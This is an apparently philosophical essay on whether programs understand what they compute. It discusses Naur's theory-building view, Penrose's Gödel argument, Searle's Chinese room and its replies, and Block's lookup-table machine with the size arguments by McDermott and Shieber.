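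One of his cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and received the full program text, notes on the design and personal advice from A. Even so, several of B's major proposals ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. B planned to add patches instead, which would have ruined the design. The members of A saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without A's help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but useless under all the additions.

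Another case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who had worked on it since the design stage found faults using little more than the annotated code and what they already knew. Other groups, who had full documentation and guidance, regularly ran into difficulties that the first group easily resolved.

Naur says that programmers who have the theory can do three things that no document can do for them: relate each part of the program to the part of the world it handles, explain why each part is the way it is, and see how best to change the program when the world changes. Someone who understands the three-digit adder can explain that it stops after three columns because the display has three digits, and knows at once what to change for a four-digit display.

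He thinks better documentation wouldn't help, because a good change depends on seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thinks nobody can spell out that kind of similarity in rules, just as nobody can spell out what makes two faces or two tunes alike. Even if he is right about the rules, it doesn't follow that only people can grasp such similarities, since trained programs now recognise faces although no programmer wrote down what makes two of them alike. His evidence is also limited to a few cases he saw or heard about, all of them large systems, whereas a careful reader could get the whole theory of the carrying program from its 200 cases and a page of notes.

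On Naur's account, there may be no author left to credit with understanding a program. He calls a program dead once the team that had its theory has broken up, and he notes that a dead program may go on running and giving useful results. It could even make no errors, though nobody would have the theory of it any longer. He says it is "strictly impossible" for new programmers to recover the theory from the documents alone.

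Programmers who work with coding agents (AI systems that write and change programs) have taken up this argument again. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) concludes that, on Naur's view, the model cannot learn the theory, so building and carrying it remain entirely the programmer's job. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) rejects Naur's view on the grounds that a coding agent starts each session with no memory of the last, so something outside the agent must hold the theory. For the most part that is the code, which people and machines can inspect, run and check.

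That is a good reason to put as much of the theory into the code as possible, but it doesn't show that all of it will fit. Naur observes that one can usually make a given change in many correct ways, only some of which respect the design. His standard suggests testing an agent that knows a program only from its text by checking whether its changes use the existing structure, as A's did, or pile up patches, as B's would have.

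### Judging that a method is right

The mathematician Roger Penrose gives a different reason for thinking that the program lacks something. In a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) considers whether a particular computation will ever stop. One program always answers "yes", and another always answers "no". For any single computation, one of them is right, but we can't learn from either program which one it is. "Algorithms do not in themselves decide questions of truth or falsity," he writes. He thinks that takes insight, and that deciding whether an algorithm is valid is not itself an algorithmic process.

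The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in a commentary on Penrose's article, supports him with a story about a parent in a jungle. In a hundred years one child has died in the river and a dozen from falling out of trees, so the river looks safer. Yesterday a crocodile ate the neighbour's child. A program that only updates the figures now counts two deaths against twelve and sends the parent's own child to swim. The parent suspects that crocodiles have moved in and that the old figures no longer apply. Gigerenzer says he knows of no general algorithm for deciding when to add new information to a calculation and when to abandon the calculation. A simple program's authors do make that decision for it, but this doesn't prove that no program could make it.

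Penrose does claim something close to a proof, based on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. For any consistent system that covers ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that the system cannot prove. Anyone who trusts the system can see that the statement is true. For every algorithm that establishes mathematical statements, there is a formal system that proves the same statements, and vice versa.

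Penrose then argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose mathematicians judge truth by following an algorithm. It corresponds to some formal system, F.
2. Mathematicians convince one another by argument, so they must all be using the same F.
3. If they could know that F was valid and was the system they used, they would see that its Gödel statement was true, which F cannot prove. So they can never know this.
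4. But mathematics does not rest on obscure rules that nobody can check. Its proofs break down into steps that anyone can see to be right.
5. So mathematicians do not judge truth by an algorithm.

If Penrose's argument worked, no program could do the part of the job in which its authors see that the method is correct. Most of the commentators who discussed the argument alongside Penrose's article thought it failed. The logician George Boolos pointed out that we can see only that, if the system is consistent, the Gödel statement is true. He thought we only hope that set theory, in which mathematicians can express nearly all their work, is consistent. Gottlob Frege trusted his own system until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield objected that every published proof could consist of simple steps even if the process in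 a mathematician's head were far too complicated to survey.

Dennett also pointed out that there is probably no practical algorithm that guarantees checkmate, yet chess programs reliably checkmate weak players. Mathematicians' brains, he argued, could likewise run algorithms that are very good at recognising truth without being infallible. Minsky had already argued in 1967 that Gödel's theorem applies only to perfectly consistent systems and that people are not that consistent.

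Penrose tried again with two arguments in *Shadows of the Mind*, and the philosopher David Chalmers answered both in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). One again assumes that any algorithm behind our reasoning would look like a list of axioms and rules that we could check one by one. Chalmers replies that the algorithm might be as complicated as a simulation of a whole brain, in which case we should not expect to see that it was sound.

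Chalmers takes Penrose's other argument more seriously. Suppose I know that a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I also know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound, and so is F with the added statement "I am F". I can then see that the Gödel statement of this larger system is true. But I am now equivalent to the larger system, which cannot prove it. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that I am a formal system, but Chalmers shows that a contradiction arises without that assumption. Take any reasoner, mechanical or not, that can do arithmetic, knows some basic facts about its own beliefs and is certain that they are consistent. Let G be the statement "I do not believe G". The reasoner can work out that believing G would make its beliefs inconsistent. Since it is certain that they are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. That is what G states,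 so it now believes G. Chalmers concludes that the contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty about its own consistency.

So Penrose has not shown that judging a method must be left to people. His yes-and-no programs do show that a program can give the right answer while nothing in it bears on whether the answer is right. Any understanding of why it is right, if anyone has it, must then lie outside the program.

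Searle's Chinese room argument imagines a man who follows a program's rules by hand without learning the language it deals with. Penrose finds the argument quite persuasive for programs that answer simple questions about short stories, but "by no means conclusive" for the enormously more complicated programs that a mind might need. He suggests that awareness may need a certain amount of complication, and that even if a program were aware, the man carrying out its steps would not have to share its awareness.

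## The Chinese room and where it puts the understanding

Searle aimed his argument at programs that the AI researcher Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the answer isn't in the story. In another story, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, so people will say that he ate it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

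Enthusiasts claimed that a computer running such a program literally understood the stories, and that the program explained how people understand them. Searle calls this position strong AI. He does not object to what he calls weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

### Three batches of Chinese writing

Searle tests a theory of mind by imagining what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes. So he imagines doing by hand what Schank's computer does:

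1. Searle knows no Chinese, and he isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. Some people lock him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch. He understands the rules perfectly well, but they pick out the Chinese symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules in English. These tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the ones he has received.
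4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and they call the English rules the program.
5. After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. To someone who only reads the answers, the Chinese ones are as good as the English ones. But he knows that he is discussing a hamburger only when he answers in English, because in Chinese he is just copying shapes.

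Searle supposes, without trying to show that it is possible, that someone has written rules good enough for the room to answer without errors. If a critic found a mistake in the room's Chinese, it would only mean that a rule needed fixing. Searle is therefore directly attacking the step from performance to understanding.

### From the room to the conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the narrow version of the argument roughly like this:

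1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the thought experiment is meant to support the second. Searle argues that a person could follow any formal rules without understanding anything. He doesn't object that Schank's programs work in the wrong way, or that two machines can give the same answers by different methods.

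In 1984 Searle gave a broader version of the argument. Programs are purely formal, because they handle symbols only by shape (syntax). Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things (semantics). Searle uses the Chinese room to support the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, and concludes that a program is not enough for a mind. He applies the same reasoning to arithmetic. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer, he argues, it will print "4" but have no idea that "4" means 4.

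Chalmers parodied the broader argument by reasoning that recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. His point is that a running program, unlike a printed one, is a physical process with physical effects. Searle can fairly answer that the crumbliness comes partly from the flour and butter, which the recipe doesn't supply. But his case then depends on what the machine is made of, which the thought experiment about the man in the room doesn't address.

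### Whose understanding is left

Searle thinks that cars and adding machines "understand nothing: they are not in that line of business." We still say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle says we do this because "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality". Our tools serve our purposes, so we find it natural to describe them as if they had purposes and beliefs themselves. He thinks that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is likewise solely in the minds of the people who program them, type in the questions and interpret the answers.

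Searle's Chinese room argument supports the claim that a program does not understand its subject, but not the separate claim that its authors do. The premises include a man and some rules, but not who wrote the rules. Suppose the authors knew no Chinese either, and had put the rules together by noting which shapes tended to follow which in thousands of recorded conversations. The man would still understand nothing, and the argument would work just as well, but no author would understand the stories.

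Turing had described a similar arrangement in 1948. He wrote a chess program in English for a person to carry out by hand, and that person could do this without knowing the rules of chess, or even that the symbols are moves in a game. Turing understood what the operator didn't, because he could play chess, but we know this from other facts about him and couldn't have inferred it from the operator's ignorance.

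Searle's remark about programmers and users also concerns only meaning. A shopper who reads a calculator's "7" as seven pounds gives the numeral its meaning, but may not know why carrying works. The calculator's programmer might know what every numeral stands for and still have copied the method from a book. So people could supply all the meaning in a calculator's outputs without any of them understanding why those outputs are correct.

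### The man who memorises the rules

According to the systems reply, which Searle says he heard at Berkeley, Searle is right that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the stored Chinese symbols and the paper on which he does his working.

Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and the stored symbols and do all the working in his head. The man can even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle says he is somewhat embarrassed to give even this answer, because he finds it so implausible that the man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone doesn't.

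Some defenders of the reply say that the man now has two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answers that the two are not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to say that the Chinese subsystem understands is that its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the question in dispute. Searle also objects that the reply would count a stomach as understanding, since we can describe it as processing information. This objection is weak, because a stomach can't answer questions about a story, but the charge that the reply assumes its conclusion is serious.

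Schmied (2004), in *Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room*, points out that if we take the rules out of the original room, the man is unchanged but the correct answers stop. So the room gave the answers, and the man alone was never equivalent to a computer running the program. This is a good point against the original story, but not against the version in which the man memorises the rules, since he then gives the answers himself. Schmied argues that this man does speak Chinese, and that Searle needs an independent reason to deny that he understands it.

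Searle's reason is that the man doesn't know the story is about hamburgers. We could check by asking him in English what he has just been discussing in Chinese. A bilingual person could tell us, but he would have no idea. This shows that the person we are talking to in English doesn't understand Chinese, but it may not settle whether anything else in his head does.

### Two minds in one head

Several philosophers have argued that something else in Searle's head might understand Chinese. David Cole points out that Searle says very little about the content of the Chinese conversation. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The replies won't give Searle's height, his breakfast or his opinions, and his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. Cole concludes that if running the program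 creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than Searle. Block also compares the man who has memorised the rules to a case of multiple personality, with two persons in one head.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. According to the systems reply, the man and his rules together understand Chinese. According to the virtual mind reply, a running program may create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the whole system. A video game can run two characters at once, one clever and one stupid, and neither description fits the console. One program might likewise answer questions as a Chinese speaker and a Korean speaker who have different memories and opinions and who each deny knowing the other's language.

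The computer scientist McCarthy makes the same point from computing practice. In a draft letter to *Scientific American*, McCarthy (1989) observes that computers constantly run one program whose job is to carry out the instructions of another. He calls the ordinary man Man1, and the personality that appears when Man1 follows the memorised rules Man2. In his account, only Man2 knows Chinese. He adds that if people ordinarily ran several mental processes at once, we might have to say which of Searle's processes wrote the article.

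In notes for a symposium on the Chinese room, McCarthy (1990) offers a one-sentence refutation: Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process with those of another process that the first might be carrying out. In a draft review of Penrose's book, McCarthy (1990) applies this to machines. One computer may run several programs at once, and they may have quite different abilities. He agrees that the hardware doesn't understand whatever its programs "understand", but accuses Searle and Penrose of confusing what a computer can do with what its program can do.

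This is a strong objection to the step from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands". We already accept that things can go on in a person's head that the person can't do knowingly. The philosopher Jack Copeland's example is the equations that some part of the brain solves when we catch a cricket ball. But the objection shows only that there could be a Man2 who understands. The evidence that he exists is the good answers, and Searle can repeat that whether good answers show understanding is the point in dispute.

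McCarthy tries to break this deadlock with an argument from code-breaking. Searle had written that the man in the room might get bored and treat the symbols as chess moves, while someone looking in the window might read them as stock-market predictions. McCarthy replies that the character for "dog" would then have to mean IBM in every sentence, and the sentences would soon stop making sense. Simple substitution ciphers in English usually have only one solution once they are longer than about 20 letters. An adding program's outputs can be read as either ordinary numbers or powers of two because sums are regular, but a long conversation will have essentially one reading.

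But a book in a lost script may also have only one sensible reading, and the book understands nothing. McCarthy's test for the program is more demanding. A scientist would look at its memory, match parts of it to goals and to statements about the world, and explain its replies by assuming that it does what it believes will achieve those goals. A book does nothing that needs such an explanation. McCarthy says we may then choose whether to say that the program "really has" these beliefs, but adds that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to one another. His argument makes it hard to maintain that the program's symbols could be given any meaning we like. People who want to know whether the symbols mean something to the program will find his last step, the comparison with other people, too quick.

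If there is a Man2, the understanding doesn't belong to the programmers either. The replies about breakfast and Mao need not match the programmers' breakfasts or opinions any more than they match Searle's. The programmers would have made something that understands Chinese, and they might know less Chinese than it does.

### A robot and some water pipes

Other critics agree that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but think that a computer with a body might. Most of us know about hamburgers because we have seen and tasted them, so in the robot reply these critics give the computer a television camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that this already gives up strong AI, because it adds something to the program. He then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs,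 but he doesn't know this and is still matching shapes.

Fodor replied to Searle in 1980 that a little man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but that another kind might work. He admitted that we don't know what the right one is. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that if the man who had memorised the rules began to act among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols mean. Crane accepts that, on this view, thinking is more than manipulating symbols. So the robot reply may explain how a machine could come to understand, but it doesn't show that a program alone is enough for understanding.

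In the brain simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading the stories and answering the questions. Proponents argue that if the speaker understands, the computer must too. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes, where each connection stands for one in the speaker's brain. The pipes produce the right Chinese answers, but Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He says the program copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

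Searle's pipe example relies on our feeling that plumbing can't understand Chinese, rather than on his knowledge that he himself doesn't. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare this with someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for us to see. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the Chinese room misleads us in the same way, by slowing the computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding. This is a good reason not to trust our feelings about plumbing. But physicists know from theory that the magnet's waves and light are the same kind of thing, and nobody has such a theory of understanding.

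The storm comparison doesn't settle the question either, because some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated adding machine gives real totals, even though a simulated storm leaves us dry. Chalmers argues that a simulation of something is also an instance of it when being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Searle thinks understanding is more like a storm than like addition because he considers it a biological phenomenon, like producing milk.

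### What Searle allows machines to do

Searle accepts that machines can think, because people are machines: "We are precisely such machines." He thinks a man-made machine could also think if its nervous system were enough like ours, and perhaps if it used quite different chemistry, as the brains of Martians might. He compares the question of other chemistry to whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, which only investigation can settle. He also allows that a digital computer could think, if that means anything we can correctly describe as running a program, because people fit that description too. He denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. In the article's abstract, he goes further and says that only a machine could think, and that it would need internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains.

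The Chinese room doesn't prove that any particular computer lacks understanding. Even if running a program is not enough for understanding, the machine that runs it might still have whatever else is needed. To rule this out, Searle must also claim that the machine is made of the wrong stuff. Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer from toilet paper and small stones, but Searle says that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong stuff, and few people will object. The claim is harder to judge for other materials, such as those in a chip, because Searle doesn't explain how brains produce understanding, so we don't know what to look for.

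### An argument that better programs can't answer

Searle assumes that the program's answers are perfect, so no improvement in a program's performance can count against his argument. McCarthy complains that Searle denies intelligence to any program, whatever it does, but sets no limit on what a program might do. Penrose did predict limits, so a program could prove him wrong.

In 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed Searle's Chinese room argument because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was still science fiction. Chatbots now converse fluently in Chinese, so that objection is out of date. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that large language models fatally undermine the argument. Better conversation alone can't do so, because Searle had already assumed that nobody could fault the room's Chinese. A successful objection would have to appeal to something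 else about the models, such as how they produce their answers.

Asking the models whether they understand doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT said it understood English words, then later agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text presumably contains many examples of both claims.

Critics also say that Searle's view makes it a mystery how understanding could have evolved. Natural selection works on what animals do, so if a creature that merely processed information could behave exactly like one that understood, understanding would give no advantage. Searle has a good reply. Selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, even though a mechanical pump can do the same job. Brains may likewise have come to produce sensible behaviour by understanding things, even if some other mechanism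 could have produced it without understanding.

The complaint about testing is harder to answer. If a system used language as well as people do in every situation, and we still denied that it understood, no conversation could reveal the difference, and the difference would not matter for anything we use language for. Searle would reply that we can look inside the system as well as talk to it. But that will settle the matter only if we know which mechanisms produce understanding, and Searle can tell us only that running a program is not enough.

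## The view that it depends on how the answers are produced

Ned Block agrees with Searle that perfect answers don't prove that a system understands, but he doesn't think that every program must lack understanding. He thinks two programs could give the same answers to every question even if only one were intelligent, because they could produce those answers in different ways. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else, and a system without thought presumably understands nothing. His 1981 article *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues for this view by describing a machine that answers perfectly but that he expects everyone to find stupid.

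### A machine that searches a list

Suppose a test of conversation lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large and clever team, with a very large grant, that lists every one in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works like this:

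1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Ned Block describes a lookup table for conversation, which has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator could type. It therefore passes even the version of Turing's test that Block improved on his opponents' behalf. Yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. In a forum post (NedBlock 2010), he compared it to a juke-box instead. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

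Block compares the machine to a two-way radio. If you talk to an intelligent person over a radio, sensible replies come out of it, but nobody credits the radio with intelligence. The machine also passes on other people's intelligence, but its programmers finished their work before you asked your question, whereas the person at the other end of the radio has to hear it first. The machine therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly, which the radio lacks, but Block claims that this capacity is not enough to make it intelligent.

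He uses his other comparison to answer the complaint that he is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and keeps relaying moves between them. Each grandmaster faces brilliant play, but it comes from the other grandmaster, through a trick Jones found in a comic book. When we learn how he did it, we stop thinking he is a genius without feeling that we have changed what "genius" means, so our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows for misleading performances.

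The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, gives a six-line program that tricks two interrogators by sending whatever each types to the other. Both have a conversation with an intelligent person, and the program contributes nothing to what is said.

### Whose intelligence it is

The first objection Block imagines is that his argument proves too much, because if the machine's intelligence is really its programmers', we could say the same of any intelligent machine. Arthur Samuel said something similar about his checkers program, insisting that nothing came out of it that people had not put in.

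Block replies that he relies on no such principle. He expects that if people ever make an intelligent machine, they will do it by giving it ways to learn and solve problems, perhaps general principles for both. In that case "the intelligence it exhibits is its own". Likewise, our intelligence is our own even if our parents worked enormously hard to make us intelligent.

His list-searching machine is different. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers, say Jones, thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation and put it on the list. The other programmers might say that Jones is very clever, and they would be right to praise Jones and not the machine.

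On this view, the credit for a system's answer depends on whether someone had already thought of that answer to that question and put it in the system. If so, the answer is evidence of that person's intelligence. If not, the system must have done something to reach it. Credit for making a system is easy to confuse with credit for what it says. A mother who taught her son to multiply deserves credit for the teaching, but he gets the credit for working out 17 × 23. If she whispers "391" to him, she gets the credit for the answer.

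Among the programs that add numbers from 0 to 999, the lookup table fails the test because, when it prints 734 for 478 + 256, it is repeating a total that somebody worked out and its authors entered. The carrying program passes because it computes the total itself.

The carrying program's method, however, came entirely from its author. The program can't learn, find a shortcut or choose a different method, which are the kinds of ability Block has in mind when he describes a machine with intelligence of its own. If we ask whether someone already thought of this way of getting the answer, the program fails. Block's reply therefore removes one reason to deny that the program understands addition, but gives no reason to say that it does.

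For the trained adder, the result depends on whether training stored that total or left a way of working it out.

Credit depends on whether the answer came ready-made, so a pupil who works out 734 for herself deserves it, although thousands of people have got that total before her. A table can also lack intelligence without repeating anybody's thoughts. Suppose the carrying program ran through all million pairs overnight and stored the totals. Nobody would have thought of most of those answers, but looking them up would take no more intelligence than looking up totals that people had worked out.

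Block addresses this problem in a footnote. He thinks his conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing is "of the most elementary sort". Asking who thought of an answer helps us decide whom to praise, but the fact that the programmers did the thinking is not what makes the machine unintelligent.

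Block thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He wishes he could say more about what it is, but points out that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one. That is a fair defence of his argument against the performance view. But he describes one clear failure without telling us how much richness is enough, so his account doesn't settle the case of the carrying program, whose processing is richer than his list's and less rich than ours.

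### A table that nobody wrote

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that the failure is clear. He agrees that if a team wrote the table, anyone who talked to the machine would in effect be talking to the team after a delay. But he thinks a table could come about another way.

Suppose a program models a person so well that we are willing to credit it with beliefs and reasoning. Programmers often use software that rewrites a program to run faster without changing what it does. For example, the software may replace a loop that repeats an instruction three times with three copies of the instruction. McDermott argues that if the program has to run for only an hour, enough changes of this sort would turn it into a vast set of instructions of the form "if the interrogator has typed this, reply with that", which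 is Block's table. The program's abilities stay the same throughout. McDermott finds no plausible step at which the intelligence would disappear, so he concludes that the table has whatever mental states the original program had.

We can do the same to the carrying program. We replace its loop with separate instructions for each of the three columns, and then combine those instructions until there is one for each pair of numbers. The result is the table with a million entries.

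But small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time, although no single hair makes the difference. Combining the instructions also involves working out that 478 and 256 make 734, so the adding is still done, but before anyone asks the question. McDermott thinks that a table of replies written by people only passes on those people's thoughts, and by the same reasoning a table made from a program would only pass on the program's. His example does show that Block was too quick to assign the intelligence to programmers, since here it would belong to another program.

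McDermott also objects to an analogy from the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who say that someone who can find square roots only by looking them up doesn't fully understand what a square root is. He replies that the analogy should compare the person to the whole machine, including the table, and not just to the part that looks things up. This is the same argument as the systems reply to Searle, and the only evidence for it is still that the answers are good.

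### Faults in the machine's conversation

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. If he is right, the example supports a version of the view that Block meant to refute. Ben-Yami cites Wittgenstein's remark that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

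The machine's conversation does look odd over more than a single hour. It can't discuss this morning's news, because its programmers finished their work before those events happened. If you came back tomorrow, it would not remember you. McDermott points out that Block's argument also needs a rule against interrogators comparing notes, since they might notice that all their conversations came from the same list.

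Block anticipates some of these complaints. A person who had been on a desert island for 25 years wouldn't know the news either, but could still be intelligent. The machine's time limit doesn't distinguish it from people, since nobody could keep up a conversation for 500 years. A critic might answer that people could go on indefinitely if they didn't die, get bored or run out of memory. Block accepts this but points out that the critic is now separating people's ability to use language from their memory and boredom. That separation is a claim about the processes that produce the behaviour, the kind of claim Block's opponents were supposed to avoid.

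Block also extends the machine to a robot. He argues that a creature's senses need to register only finitely many patterns in any given period, so programmers could in principle list a response to each possible sequence of them. If the list covered a whole lifetime, the robot could remember yesterday's visitor and comment on the news. Ben-Yami's diagnosis is plausible for the hour-long machine, but it is hard to see what behavioural fault this robot would have.

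Some philosophers would say that such a robot has a mind. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that runs an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment the computer looks up the state of the body's senses in one column, sends the body the response listed in the next, and opens whichever sheet the third column names. Pelczar argues that any system with the same inputs and outputs as your brain has the same mental properties, whatever its internal wiring. He acknowledges that most people in the field now think the wiring matters.

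Someone on Pelczar's side could reply to the chess story that Jones can't make a move without the grandmasters, whereas the spreadsheets would keep working after their makers died. This does make the spreadsheets more independent than Jones, but it doesn't make their processing any richer, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts Block's comparison to a toaster.

### A table too big for the universe

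Many computer scientists think we can ignore Block's machine because nobody could ever build it. An interrogator who types a 100-word message from a vocabulary of 20,000 words could produce 20,000¹⁰⁰ different strings, or about 10⁴³⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only one string in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, there would be about 10³³⁰ messages to answer, or 10²⁵⁰ for every atom.

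Yet people answer new messages of 100 words every day. A program that can do this and still fit in the world must exploit structure, meaning that it handles many cases together by using what they have in common. In McDermott's example, the interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks for the name. A table needs separate entries for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, while a program that stores the name in one place and fetches it later can use the same instructions for all of them.

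Addition works the same way once the numbers are long enough. Any phone could store a table of sums for numbers up to 999, but a table for 40-digit numbers would need about 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. The carrying program adds them using the same 200 cases. If a program gives the right total for any 40-digit numbers an examiner makes up, we can be confident that it isn't using a table of sums.

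Shieber works out how long a conversation must be to expose a table. He first estimates the most information the universe could hold, assuming one bit in every region of the smallest size that physics allows. This comes to about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, and each extra bit doubles the number of conversations the table must cover. Doubling about 670 times gives 10²⁰⁰, so a table as big as the universe would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at normal speed.

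A machine also has to fetch its replies, and no signal can travel faster than light, so a store the size of the universe would be far too slow. Shieber (2014) took this into account in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* and lowered the limit on conversation length to about 27 seconds. A store a mile in radius that held a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds.

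These limits concern a table that covers every possible conversation, but an examiner has time for only a few, and a small table could hold those. Shieber therefore needs a way to infer from the answers the examiner sees how the system would answer other questions. He compares the examiner to someone throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If three-quarters of a large number of darts land on red, the patch almost certainly covers more than half the board. Likewise, if a system could reply sensibly to at most half of all possible openings, its chance of doing so for three-quarters of 100 random openings is about 1 in 500. For 1,000 openings, the chance is about 1 in 10²⁷.

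Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing a test can't strictly prove that a system is intelligent. He thinks, though, that passing can come so close to proof that the difference has no practical importance. His argument rules out tables, but he says that some other objection to the test might still succeed.

### From compactness to understanding

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how critics of Searle extend the size argument. They claim that we can explain how a small, efficient program converses so well only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this response extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. If it were right, a small program would have a mind and a huge one that gave exactly the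 same answers would not, and their difference in size would be the reason.

One of Block's replies to the size argument is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This works against anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, but it doesn't help us judge an actual system, which can't be a machine of that kind. He also suggests that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole list could fit in a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that modern physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides.

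A better reply is that the size argument supports Block's position. People who say that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an impossibly large store have added a condition about what goes on inside the system. They therefore agree with him that good answers are not enough and that it matters how the system produces them. They disagree with him only about whether an examiner can tell from the answers how the system produced them.

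Block also doubts that being compact is enough. He imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It has no list of replies, and it can keep going for a decade on the same equations. Block says this computer is arguably not intelligent, because it is doing physics to imitate someone who is thinking. Shieber reports that Block has since said this conclusion goes too far, and the argument does seem to rule out a great deal. A computer that reproduced everything happening in your brain would be doing much more than searching a list.

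The size argument therefore preserves part of the inference from performance to understanding. A system that keeps answering well over an enormous range of questions is almost certainly not just looking its answers up. That conclusion depends on how the test was run. Shieber points out that an examiner could secretly stick to topics the system's makers had prepared for, and that people who read the transcript afterwards could not tell. The system must also be working alone, since Shieber's relay program is only six lines long and can talk about anything.

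Passing a fair test shows only that the system uses some structure in its subject. For conversation that structure must be very rich, since the system has to keep track of names, topics and reasons, but for addition it can be simple. A program that is never wrong about 40-digit sums must have a method that works for every pair of numbers. Carrying is such a method, and a program can follow it without understanding why it works.

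## Correct results that a program's authors do not understand

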